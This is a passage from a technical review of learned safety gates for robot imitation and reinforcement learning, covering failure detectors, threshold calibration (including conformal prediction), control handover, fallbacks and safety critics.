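*SAFE* needs failures as well. Fitting its detector typically takes less than a minute, but each label records whether a run by the old learner failed, and the new learner might have succeeded from the same states. Updating the labels requires new runs, including new failures. For the real-robot tests, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, or 780 in all, which would be a lot of work to repeat after every round of training.

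### Distance in feature space

A gate that has only examples of normal operation can still measure how far the current state is from them. The result depends heavily on how distance is defined.

Take a feature vector with two uncorrelated components, each measured from its average. The first is a car's speed in metres per second, with a variance of 1, and the second is its sideways position in metres, with a variance of 0.01. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats them alike, so the point (1, 0) is at distance 1 and the point (0, 0.5) at distance 0.5. *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how much each direction normally varies:

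D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the examples and Σ is their covariance matrix. With the two variances above, the distance becomes √(x₁²/1 + x₂²/0.01). The point (1, 0) is still at distance 1, but (0, 0.5) is now at √(0.25/0.01) = 5, so the ranking reverses. The new ranking is right for this car, because driving one metre per second faster than average is ordinary, while driving half a metre off the usual line is five standard deviations from the mean.

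But the same rule magnifies changes in any component that varied little in the recordings, whether or not it matters. Suppose a third component measures image brightness and has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the recordings, which were all made on one overcast afternoon. If the sun comes out and brightness rises by 0.1, the Mahalanobis distance is 10, twice that of the half-metre drift.

Mahalanobis distance also treats the data as a single cloud around one centre. If an expert passes an obstacle 1.5 metres to the left or 1.5 metres to the right equally often, the mean position is at the obstacle, and a car heading straight for it has a sideways distance of zero from the mean. *Nearest-neighbour distance*, measured to the closest recorded example or averaged over the closest few, is 1.5 metres there and would trigger the alarm. To use it, the gate must store the examples and search them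 at every step, and it also needs a threshold. Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that set the threshold at three times the average nearest-neighbour distance in the dataset, a choice they call ad hoc.

Laskey (2018), in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, objects that nearest neighbours use only local information. A few stray examples that happen to lie close together make each other look normal, however far they are from the rest of the data. His method, SHIV, instead draws a boundary around the data with a *one-class support vector machine*. A state x lies inside the boundary if

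Σ αᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖² / 2σ²) ≥ ρ

where the xᵢ are recorded states, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ so that roughly a chosen share of the data falls inside. The width σ determines how far the influence of each example extends. At the obstacle, with one example on each side and equal weights of 1, a σ of 0.5 metres gives a sum of 1.00 at either example and 0.02 in the middle, so the boundary can exclude the collision. With a σ of 3 metres, the sum is 1.61 at the examples and 1.76 in the middle, so the collision counts as more normal than either safe pass. Laskey warns that a large σ is dangerous if the right action changes sharply from one state to the next.

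SHIV fits one boundary around the states where the learner's action matches the expert's and another around the states where it doesn't. The expert labels each state unless it falls inside the first boundary and outside the second. The learner keeps control throughout, so SHIV saves the expert's time but doesn't protect the robot. A safety gate could use the same boundaries to switch control between the learner and the expert.

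SHIV's features are unusual by current standards. In the driving simulator, it used a histogram of edge directions in the image, a list of 27,936 numbers. A fixed formula computes these numbers, so retraining the learner cannot change them.

Laskey also argues for using distance from the data rather than the learner's own confidence, because confidence comes from a model fitted to old states, and a learner that controls the robot keeps reaching new ones. He cites a finding from ordinary supervised learning that, when training and test data differ, choosing training examples by disagreement among models can do worse than choosing them at random. This is a reason for caution about ensemble gates, though the finding doesn't concern safety. He reports that SHIV had half the error rate of methods based on kernel density estimation, which scores a state by the density of the data around it and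 can need exponentially more data as the number of features grows.

### Harmless novelty

A robot can succeed in situations that are far from its familiar data. For example, one that has always worked with red blocks may handle blue ones perfectly well. Römer, Kobras and colleagues propose FIPER, a method that tries to separate such cases from real problems by requiring two warning signs at once.

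One sign is novelty in the policy's image features, which FIPER measures by *random network distillation*. This uses two small networks, g with random weights that never change, and f, which trains to copy g's output on features from successful runs. The score is

s(o) = ‖f(h(o)) − g(h(o))‖

On familiar features, f copies well and the score is low. On unfamiliar ones, f has had no practice and the outputs drift apart.

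The other sign is the policy's uncertainty about what to do. FIPER samples a batch of action sequences, sorts the values for each step into bins and computes the entropy, which is low when most samples fall into a few bins. At the obstacle with two good routes, the samples split equally between two bins, and the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. An aimless policy whose samples spread evenly over ten bins has an entropy of 2.3.

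FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. It needs only successful runs for training, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, such as pushing a chair or folding a rope into a pretzel, and induced failures by changing the objects or their positions. They sorted the runs by outcome and by whether the scene had been changed. A useful score should be higher for a failure in a normal scene than for a success in a changed one, and on average both of FIPER's scores were. An older method, which measures the distance from the current features to the nearest cluster of familiar ones, mostly did not separate these two cases and raised false alarms in 76 per cent of successful runs.

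FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78 per cent, against 69 for the best earlier method. Action entropy alone reached 74 per cent and feature novelty alone 67. Novelty's weakness is clearest in the task of pushing a T-shaped block, where the changes included the block's shape and size. Feature novelty was right only 55 per cent of the time on this task, barely better than chance, and in the failures it caught, the alarm came on average after 2 per cent of the maximum run length. It was apparently reacting to the block rather than to what the robot did with it.

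Whether to require both signs depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. With one type of threshold, requiring both caught 91 per cent of failures and flagged 35 per cent of successes, while accepting either caught every failure but flagged 95 per cent of successes. For robots that could hurt someone, Römer and colleagues suggest accepting either sign with a more conservative threshold, which caught 93 per cent of failures, flagged 57 per cent of successes and fired earlier. Requiring both signs misses a policy that is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene, because it shows only one of them.

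These figures are probably somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type using its results on the same five tasks. The policies had also finished training, so the study does not show how quickly the scores would become outdated for a learner that changes every round.

### SAFE: one set of features, several measures

A gate that has seen failures can learn what they look like instead of treating everything new as suspect. *SAFE* trains a small network on a VLA's last-layer features, using runs labelled only as failed or successful, with no record of when the trouble began. In the simpler of its two versions, the network g converts the features e at each step into a number between 0 and 1 (through the sigmoid function σ), and the score is the running total:

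sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Training pushes the sum towards t in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. The other version replaces the sum with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

The idea rests on how one of the VLAs failed in LIBERO's simulated household tasks. Its features ended up in the same region of the feature space whatever the task. The researchers call this region a "failure zone" and link it to the VLA's main way of failing, in which the arm twists into odd positions outside the camera's view. If failures look alike across tasks, a detector trained on some tasks should work on others.

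To test this, they kept some tasks out of the detector's training. They also applied older measures to the same VLA's features, scoring each state by how much closer it was to failed runs than to successful ones. On the real arm, every method used exactly the same features. In simulation, each could choose how to average them. The table gives the area under the curve in per cent, with 50 for guessing:

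| Measure applied to the VLA's features | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67 | 76 | 54 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Nearest neighbours, by angle only | 74 | 80 | 60 |
| Distance to cluster centres | 58 | 52 | 50 |
| Random network distillation | 66 | 62 | 46 |
| SAFE, running total | 78 | 87 | 64 |
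| SAFE, recurrent network | 77 | 77 | 59 |

Even with the same features, results on the real arm's familiar tasks range from near guessing to 87, depending on the measure. Plain nearest neighbours match or beat the recurrent version of SAFE on the real arm. Mahalanobis distance does worse than nearest neighbours on new tasks, possibly because of the brightness problem, where features that hardly vary across the familiar tasks produce huge distances as soon as the task changes.

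None of the measures worked well on new tasks with the real arm, where the best score was only 64. The researchers suggest that these tasks were more varied and that their failures had less in common. A plot of the features showed no clear failure zone. The strongest evidence for a shared failure zone therefore comes from simulation.

*SAFE* also reports that on LIBERO, with one VLA, the detector predicted 40 per cent of the failures after the first time step. The arm has barely moved by then, so the detector can only be responding to the task and the starting layout. Such a forecast could help decide whether to attempt the task at all. A gate that acted on it would hand whole episodes to the expert, and the learner would get no practice on the tasks it finds hardest. Nobody took control during the recorded runs, so the experiments don't show what a takeover at the time of the alarm would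 have achieved.

### TimelyDAgger: a gate between seeing and acting

Inside many VLAs, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, then passes features to a separate module that produces the movement. *TimelyDAgger*, from September 2026, puts its gate at this connection, which it calls the bridge. The camera image can look new long before the learner needs help, and inconsistent actions may appear only after the learner makes a mistake. Bridge features already reflect the instruction and are available before the movement is produced.

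The gate needs only successful demonstrations:

1. Run the demonstrations through the learner and store each bridge feature vector z. Compute their mean μ.
2. Find the r directions in which the vectors vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA) and put them in the columns of a matrix V.
3. During a run, compute the part of the deviation that those directions cannot reproduce, s = ‖(I − VVᵀ)(z − μ)‖.
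4. Hand over to the expert if s exceeds a threshold based on the highest scores in successful runs. The expert finishes the episode.

In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 0.01, keeping one direction (r = 1) means keeping the first component. The point (0, 0.5) then scores 0.5, while (1, 0) and (10, 0) both score 0, even though (10, 0) is ten standard deviations from the mean. The gate does not detect departures of any size along the directions in which the demonstrations vary most. This may rarely matter if failures push the features in new directions, and in the example that *TimelyDAgger* plots, the failed runs did lie further from the reference directions than the successful ones.

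After each takeover, the method adjusts its threshold γ according to what the expert did first:

γ ← γ · exp(−βy)

If the expert began by undoing the robot's last movement, the takeover came too late, so y is 1 and the threshold falls. If the expert undid nothing and the learner would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the takeover came too early, so y is −1 and the threshold rises. Otherwise y is 0. If β is 0.1, a late takeover multiplies the threshold by 0.90 and an early one by 1.11.

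For safety, this feedback is lopsided. An episode without a takeover leaves the threshold unchanged even if the learner failed, so a false permit that lasts to the end of the episode has no effect on the gate. A single early takeover, however, makes the gate more permissive in every state of the task.

The experiments covered 15 combinations of 11 simulated manipulation tasks and three VLAs. Each learner had trained on a narrow range of scenes and then encountered objects in new positions or poses, or different objects. After retraining on the same number of expert actions, TimelyDAgger's learners succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 52 per cent for Diff-DAgger, 49 per cent for complete expert demonstrations and 47 per cent for a rule that stood in for human-gated control. The rule called the expert after a predefined sign of failure, so its result is weak evidence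 about real supervisors, who may step in earlier.

As a failure detector, the bridge score beat five alternatives in 13 of the 15 combinations. Its lead was often narrow, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94 per cent, against 91 for the closest alternative. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because the runs came from both normal and altered scenes and the learner presumably failed mostly in the altered ones. A gate that detected only the alteration would therefore have scored well too. Unlike in the FIPER study, the researchers did not separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

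One controlled experiment tested the timing of takeovers separately from the choice of features by having the expert take over at a fixed step in every run. The task was to open a drawer and then grasp an object in an unfamiliar pose. With the same number of expert actions for training, the final success rate was 42 per cent when the expert took over at once and 78 per cent when it took over at step 80. After an immediate takeover, much of the expert's data covered opening the drawer, which the learner could already do.

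The best time for an expert to take over may be later for teaching than for safety, though. In these simulations, the expert was a program that the researchers assumed could complete the task from any takeover state, so a late takeover wasted data but did no damage. On a real robot that plugged a cable into a board, TimelyDAgger's learner had the highest success rate at both new board positions. The figures come from "selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials" per method, and the paper doesn't explain how the sequences were selected.

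### Few direct comparisons

These results do not show which feature space is best, because the methods also differ in their scores and thresholds. Few studies change only the features. The table in *SAFE* instead keeps the features fixed and changes the measure. *SAFE* also tried different ways of averaging the features, and features from before and after a final normalisation step, but it lists only the settings that worked best.

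The FIPER study applies the same method, random network distillation, to two inputs. With the policy's image features, balanced accuracy was 67 per cent, and the alarm in a failed run came on average after 18 per cent of the maximum run length. With the policy's generated actions, the figures were 62 and 34 per cent. This suggests that failures can be detected earlier from what the policy receives than from its actions, but the two versions also used different window lengths and threshold types. *TimelyDAgger* compares alarms from the camera input, the bridge and the actions, and finds that more of the bridge alarms came at a good time for a takeover. It doesn't explain how the camera and action alarms were computed, so the three kinds may differ in more than their input.

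We still need a test that trains the same classifier on each of measured state, raw pixels, the learner's activations and pretrained features, using the same runs, and counts the dangerous states each version misses. Zhang and Cho had most of what they needed for this test in 2016. Their simulator recorded lane position, heading and the distances to other cars with every frame, so they could also have trained the safety classifier on those measurements and found out how much information the learner's last convolutional layer had lost.

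## Setting the threshold and handing over control

A gate's score affects the machine only once a designer has chosen a threshold for it. If designers knew the chance of a crash at each score, they could set the threshold by weighing how bad it is to allow an unsafe action against how bad it is to block a safe one. Scores that measure doubt, deviation or distance in feature space don't come with a known chance of a crash, so designers base the threshold on something they can observe, such as the moments when people took over or the scores of past runs.

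### Averaging the doubt at human takeovers

In HG-DAgger, a human driver decides when to take over, and the software records the learner's doubt at each takeover. After training, Kelly and colleagues set the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of these records. They leave out the earlier ones because the learner at that stage was less like the final one.

A mean is an odd choice for a safety threshold, because some takeovers nearly always happen at doubts below it. Suppose the last four takeovers came at doubts of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. The mean is 0.04, and a gate with that threshold would have left the learner in control at three of the four. The driver's reaction time may also raise the threshold. If doubt grows as the car nears an obstacle, it is higher when the driver turns the wheel than when the driver first notices the danger.

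Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold in simulation, on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. The trained learner drove alone from starting states on either side of the threshold. When it started inside the estimated permitted set, it had 0.607 collisions and left the road 0.607 times per 1,000 metres. When it started outside, it had 7.533 collisions and left the road 12.092 times per 1,000 metres.

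Doubt therefore separated safer starts from riskier ones. But even inside the permitted set, the learner hit something about every 1.6 kilometres. Some starts outside that set may also have already been off the road, since starting positions ranged up to six metres either side of the median and the two lanes together are only six metres wide.

Kelly and colleagues also tested the threshold by mapping the permitted set onto the road for 40 random layouts of obstacle cars and comparing it with the free space. The learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure they tried. In the layout they illustrate, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas count as safe, so a designer has little room for error.

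On the real car, with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger learner had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger learner had one collision and one road departure, and the behaviour cloning learner had one collision and six departures. The published rates imply that the DAgger and behaviour cloning learners each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues warn that so little data limits the statistical significance.

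A human did the gating during training, and Kelly and colleagues computed the threshold afterwards to assess the finished learner. They did not use it to switch control in any of these tests, and they leave its use as an automatic gate to future work.

### A budget for human effort

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds to match a budget, the share of time steps in which the robot may ask for help. For a budget of 1 per cent, Hoque and colleagues set the doubt threshold at the 99th percentile of the doubt scores from all the states the learner has visited so far, and they set the threshold for task risk the same way from the risk scores. When a simulated arm threaded rings over a peg, doubt triggered takeovers in 1.15 per cent of steps and risk in 0.79 per cent. Each figure is close to the budget, but their sum is nearly twice the budget.

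Setting the threshold as a percentile of the scores saves the designer from retuning a number whose units mean little, but it also fixes how often the gate fires, regardless of how dangerous the learner is. Suppose one learner is in danger in 5 per cent of its steps and another in 0.1 per cent, and the gate triggers a request for help in 1 per cent of steps for both. Even if the score ranks the states perfectly, the gate lets the first learner continue in four out of five dangerous steps, and nine out of ten requests for the second are unnecessary.

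Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators may be available. That is reasonable for a robot that fails harmlessly, but not for a car, which is no less dangerous at night.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, explain the reasoning. A designer has one score from each of N past runs, and a new run is about to start. Assume that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the N + 1 runs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among them, so the chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest old score is k / (N + 1), if there are no ties. For an error level ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest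 score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and an error level of 5 per cent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The new score exceeds it with a probability of at most 5 per cent, whatever the distribution of the scores.

Each run has to contribute a single score to the calibration, usually its highest, because successive steps of a run resemble one another and are not exchangeable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole runs for this reason, and this bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per step would be too high to be useful, because if the steps were independent, 99.4 per cent of 100-step runs would contain at least one false alarm.

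Lower error levels require more runs because k can't exceed N. An error level of 5 per cent requires at least 19 runs, and one of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task, the minimum for a 5 per cent error level, so its threshold is the highest score among those runs.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of calibration runs the designer might have collected, so the error rate with a particular set can exceed the bound. With 19 runs, the true error rate is above 10 per cent if all 19 scores fall in the lowest 90 per cent of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. By the same reasoning, the true rate is above the promised 5 per cent in 38 per cent of cases. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based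 Robot Control* (2022) found that its conformal failure predictors met the bound on average, but many individual ones did not.

### Successful runs bound only the false stops

Most designers calibrate on successful runs, because failures are hard to collect. The guarantee is then only that at most 5 per cent of new successful runs will trigger the gate. It does not limit how many failures the gate misses. A random score would also meet this guarantee, because the gate would stop 5 per cent of successful runs, but it would miss 95 per cent of failures.

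FIPER raises an alarm when both novelty and action uncertainty are high. Römer and colleagues point out that their bound applies to recognising successes, not failures. With a constant conformal threshold, FIPER let 87 per cent of successful runs pass but caught only 59 per cent of failures. A more sensitive version, with a threshold that varies over the run, has no guarantee.

In the tests by Römer and colleagues, even the rate of false stops exceeded the bound. They averaged their results over error levels from 1 to 10 per cent, so the bound averaged 5.5 per cent, but 13 per cent of successful runs triggered an alarm. This is probably because the test included altered scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. They also calibrated on the same runs they had used to train the novelty detector, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee's assumptions.

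Calibrating on successful runs may also set the threshold too high, because some successes are unsafe. If the calibration set includes the run in which the arm knocked a bottle off the coffee can, for example, the gate may permit similar runs in future.

### Calibrating on unsafe states

To bound the false permits, the designer needs examples of unsafe states. Feldman and colleagues have a person watch the robot and stop each run when it becomes unsafe, which marks the state at that moment as unsafe. In later runs, the gate raises an alert if the current state is within a distance r of any marked state. To find r, the software computes the distance from each marked state to the nearest other marked state and takes the k-th smallest of these distances, where k comes from the same formula as before. With 25 unsafe states and an error level of 20 per cent, 26 × 0.8 is 20.8, which rounds up to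 21, so r is the 21st smallest distance.

The gate then misses at most 20 per cent of future unsafe runs, again on average over calibration sets. This holds for any distance measure, though a poor one causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state, so that a state close to both safe and unsafe examples is less likely to trigger an alarm.

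In simulation, a quadcopter whose controller did not know where the obstacles were hit an obstacle in 52 per cent of its flights. With the warning system, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision. The guarantee is much weaker than this result. It allows a miss rate of 20 per cent, so if 52 per cent of flights would become unsafe, about 10 per cent of all flights could crash without an alert. To bring that down to one in a thousand, the designer would need a permitted miss rate below 0.2 per cent and more than 500 recorded crashes.

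Only a simulator can supply that many crashes. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, also bound the missed alerts, combining conformal prediction with a simulator of the robot and its surroundings. They applied the method to driver warnings and robotic grasping.

The bound on missed alerts does not ensure that an alert comes early enough to help. Its proof considers only the last state of an unsafe run, so an alert counts even if it comes at the moment the person would have stopped the robot. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking the state several steps before a failure instead, so that the region that triggers alerts includes the states leading up to danger.

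### Retraining the learner breaks the guarantee

Each round of training changes the learner, so it visits different states and gets different scores. Its runs are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. For example, if retraining lowers the learner's uncertainty everywhere, the old threshold permits more actions than before, even if the learner has not become safer.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges a related problem for finished policies, which is that exchangeability holds only approximately when it calibrates on familiar tasks and monitors new ones. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) accounts for such changes by including the *total variation distance* between the calibration runs and the later runs in its bound on missed failures. This distance is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two sets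 of runs. If it is 0.3, an error level of 5 per cent gives a bound of only 35 per cent. During training, the designer would seldom know the distance.

Calibrating again after every round restores the guarantee but exposes the robot to more risk. Calibrating to an error level of 5 per cent takes 19 successful runs with the learner in control throughout. The new gate can't protect the robot during these runs because its threshold depends on them. A learner that succeeds half the time would need about 38 runs, half of which would fail.

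Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, propose an adaptive remedy called ConformalDAgger. It puts an interval around each of the learner's actions and adjusts the interval's width while the robot works. In simplified form, the interval runs from a − q to a + q, and whenever the expert supplies an action, the software updates q:

q ← q + (γ / p)(err − α)

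Here err is 1 if the expert's action lies outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it lies inside (a hit), α is the target rate of misses, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving the expert's action at that step. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.01 and the expert acts at every step. A miss increases q by 0.009 and a hit reduces it by 0.001, so the width settles where there are nine hits for every miss. If the robot receives the expert's action at only a fifth of the steps, each adjustment is five times as large. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

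This works without exchangeability. Over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches α even if the learner or the expert changes. But a miss means the expert would have acted differently, so the guarantee limits deviation from the expert rather than harm. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite, and their algorithm resets the interval at the start of every episode. The width at which the robot asks for help still needs tuning by hand. The interval also widens only after the expert's actions have revealed errors, so it provides no warning of the first one.

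In one simulation, a robot arm learned to move a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a different goal partway through training. With ConformalDAgger, the expert's share of the time steps rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent in the first episode after the switch, compared with about 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger. The learner also adapted faster with ConformalDAgger. When the expert stayed the same, or only the robot's starting position changed, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the older methods.

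Zhao and colleagues also used a real robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard with a sponge. When the expert changed from straight strokes to a zigzag, the robot requested more help, and after retraining its zigzag was more distinct than those of EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger. The human also took over at random with a probability of 20 per cent, which provided labels even when the robot had not requested any. These are good results for a learner whose teacher changes, but the experiments did not measure harm.

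### Taking control and giving it back

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to take control from the learner and to return it. If the deviation hovers near the threshold, control passes back and forth. With a threshold of 0.008 and deviations of 0.009, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.007, control switches at every step.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two thresholds. The expert takes over when the predicted deviation reaches the higher one and returns control only when the deviation falls below the lower one. With thresholds of 0.008 and 0.002, the expert would keep control through the whole sequence above. Engineers call this gap *hysteresis*, and a thermostat uses it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. During a takeover, LazyDAgger computes the true deviation from the expert's actions instead of relying on the classifier, so a wrong prediction can't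 end the takeover early.

Rapid switching can be dangerous. Kelly and colleagues note that switching between two policies can make a machine unstable even if each policy is stable alone. People also tend to overcorrect when they notice that their commands take effect only some of the time. In aircraft, a pilot's successive overcorrections can build up into oscillations.

Hoque and colleagues compared SafeDAgger's rule with LazyDAgger's on an ABB YuMi robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. They used the same trained policy with both rules, and a human provided the takeovers. The robot succeeded in 2 of 10 trials with SafeDAgger's rule and in 8 of 10 with LazyDAgger's. Takeovers lasted 1.3 actions on average with SafeDAgger's rule and 4.1 with LazyDAgger's. In five of the eight failures with SafeDAgger's rule, the robot reached the limit on the number of actions.

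The remaining failures, three with SafeDAgger's rule and two with LazyDAgger's, happened because the gate did not call the human even though the deviation was high. Both methods take control from the learner in the same way, so LazyDAgger's second threshold prevents the gate from returning control to the learner too early but does not prevent false permits.

Longer takeovers don't always help. On the ring task, trained robots with a human available succeeded less often under LazyDAgger than under SafeDAgger. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions so that the learner sees more of the states around a difficult one. This improved the learner on simulated walking and running robots, but on a real machine the noise would disturb the expert just when the learner is in trouble. The cloth test did not use it.

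ThriftyDAgger has a stricter rule for returning control. The deviation must be below its average in the states the expert visited, and the task risk must be below the median for the states the learner has visited. The human takes over at the 99th percentile of risk, so the gap between the two risk thresholds is wide. In successful training episodes on the ring task, takeovers lasted about 50 actions, compared with about 5 for SafeDAgger.

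Under the burden formula, B = C × (L + I), a few long takeovers can take less of a person's time than many short ones. With a switching delay (L) of 10 steps, four takeovers (C) of 5 actions each (I) take 4 × (10 + 5) = 60 steps, while one takeover of 20 actions takes 10 + 20 = 30. The expert performs 20 actions in both cases.

If switching takes no time, the human's burden depends only on the number of actions, and short takeovers can require less work. In the cloth test, LazyDAgger saved 32 switches between human and robot but required 9 more human actions. It therefore reduced the burden if each switch took more than 0.28 (9/32) of the time needed for one action. On two simulated walking robots, the break-even delay was higher, at 4.3 and 7.6 steps per switch.

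The formula counts only the time the human spends switching and acting. It leaves out the effort of watching the robot between takeovers, which is the main burden of HG-DAgger, and any damage the robot does while it waits for the human.

### Reaction time

LazyDAgger assumes that the task can pause during a handover. That is realistic for a cloth on a table, but a car at 22 metres a second covers 22 metres during a one-second takeover, before the driver has done anything to avoid the danger. Braking takes up more distance. If v is the speed, t the time from the alarm until the fallback acts, and a the deceleration, the gate has to raise the alarm at a distance of at least

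d = vt + v² / 2a

from a stationary obstacle. With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, braking from 22 metres a second takes about 35 metres. An automatic brake that responds in 0.1 seconds needs about 37 metres in total, a driver who takes one second needs 57, and a driver who takes two seconds needs 79.

With an obstacle 50 metres ahead, the car is therefore still in the permitted set if the automatic brake takes over, but not if either driver does. A threshold that worked in a simulator, where a program took over instantly, may be far too lax for a human. The version of SafeDAgger's classifier that predicts deviation one second ahead would give the slower driver too little time even to take the wheel. Averaging the score over recent steps makes a gate less jumpy but also adds to t.

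Kelly and colleagues state that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks where the human can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. Their simulated safety test began at 4 to 5 metres a second, so a one-second delay would have taken up only about 5 of the roughly 30 metres between obstacles.

### When the machine cannot simply stop

Stopping is the simplest fallback and suits a robot arm moving through free space, but it can be the wrong choice elsewhere. A car that stops in the fast lane becomes an obstacle, a walking robot that freezes mid-stride falls over, and an aeroplane has to keep flying. Even an arm may keep squeezing an object if it freezes while pressing on it.

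Such machines need a fallback that first brings them to a state where they can stop safely, for instance by pulling over or landing. For a quadcopter, Feldman and colleagues list three responses to an alert: hovering, a human takeover, or a backup controller that steers towards states recorded in earlier safe flights.

The permitted set should include only states from which the chosen fallback can still recover after its delay. For example, switching to a hover doesn't help a quadcopter that is already too close to a wall to brake. The designer therefore has to choose the fallback before setting the threshold.

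A machine can also combine two fallbacks by automatically slowing down or moving to a safe place, then waiting for a person to take over. The person's reaction time then matters much less, because the automatic response in effect creates the pause that LazyDAgger assumes. However, this response must be fast and reliable, and the learner's training doesn't benefit until the person takes over.

### Protection that does not depend on the gate

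Any learned gate will miss some dangers, so a real machine needs protection that works when the gate fails. In HG-DAgger's vehicle test, the human expert used an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals, and a separate safety driver monitored the car at all times. Some test drives had to stop because pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area, and pedestrians did not affect the learner's doubt.

A force limit can play a similar role on a robot arm. It compares a measured force with a fixed threshold, so it needs no training and stays the same when the learner changes. It responds only after contact, so it can limit how hard the arm presses on a person but can't stop the arm from knocking over a cup. An emergency stop works only if someone reaches the button in time and the machine is safe once its motors lose power.

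A backup to a safety gate helps most if it fails for different reasons from the gate. Suppose each misses one dangerous event in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only one event in a hundred. If they share a camera, and a dirty lens makes both fail in 5 per cent of dangerous events, they miss at least 5 per cent together. A force sensor is therefore a better backup for a camera-based gate than a second network that uses the same images.

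Independent protection also makes a gate harder to evaluate. If a safety driver prevents a crash, the crash count stays at zero even though the gate failed. Experimenters should therefore report how often the safety driver intervened or the force limit was triggered. Kelly and colleagues did not report how often the safety driver intervened in their vehicle test.

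## Learned safety critics for trial-and-error learning

Most of the gates described so far rely on an expert who can show the right action or take over. A reinforcement learner may have no such expert, and it tries things no expert would do as it searches for reward. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, a person has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can continue learning.

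Without an expert to compare the learner with, a gate could still use the learner's uncertainty, but uncertainty is a poorer guide to danger here. Menda and colleagues could treat familiar states as fairly safe because an expert driver keeps away from walls, but a learner that repeatedly hits a wall becomes familiar with those states too. The gate therefore has to predict harm directly. In reinforcement learning, a *critic* is a network that scores actions by their likely consequences, and a *safety critic* scores them by the chance of a future safety violation.

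### Scoring an action by the harm that may follow

Let cₜ be 1 if the state sₜ violates a safety rule, for example because a block has toppled, and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at its first violation. The safety critic estimates

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ Σ γᵏ cₜ₊ₖ ]

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This has the same form as ThriftyDAgger's value function, with a detector for violations in place of the goal detector. Training works in the same way and moves Q(sₜ, aₜ) towards the target

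y = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) · γ · Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

A violating state has a target of 1, the step before it a target of γ, and the step before that γ².

The discount γ strongly affects which actions the gate permits. In their trial on a surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ to 0.55 and allowed actions with Q of at most 0.05. An action that leads to a certain collision five steps later scores 0.55⁵, or just over 0.05, so the gate blocks it. If the collision is six steps away, the action scores 0.028 and passes. An action with a 9 per cent chance of an immediate collision scores 0.0495 and also passes, so the limit of 0.05 does not correspond to a 5 per cent chance of a collision. A higher γ would give earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too high, the risk spreads over so many states that the critic hardly distinguishes safe ones from unsafe ones.

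The score also depends on the policy that chooses the next action, aₜ₊₁, because the target uses that action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, point out that a cautious action can look dangerous if the data include the learner's first random attempts, because reckless actions followed it. They therefore train the critic on runs in which the gate was already filtering the learner's actions.

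### What happens to a rejected action

At each step the learner proposes an action and the critic scores it. If the score is at or below the limit, the machine carries out the action. Otherwise the gate needs a fallback. Three papers from October 2020 established the main options. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier proposal, from 2008, that combined a learned "safety function" with a backup policy for an industrial plant.

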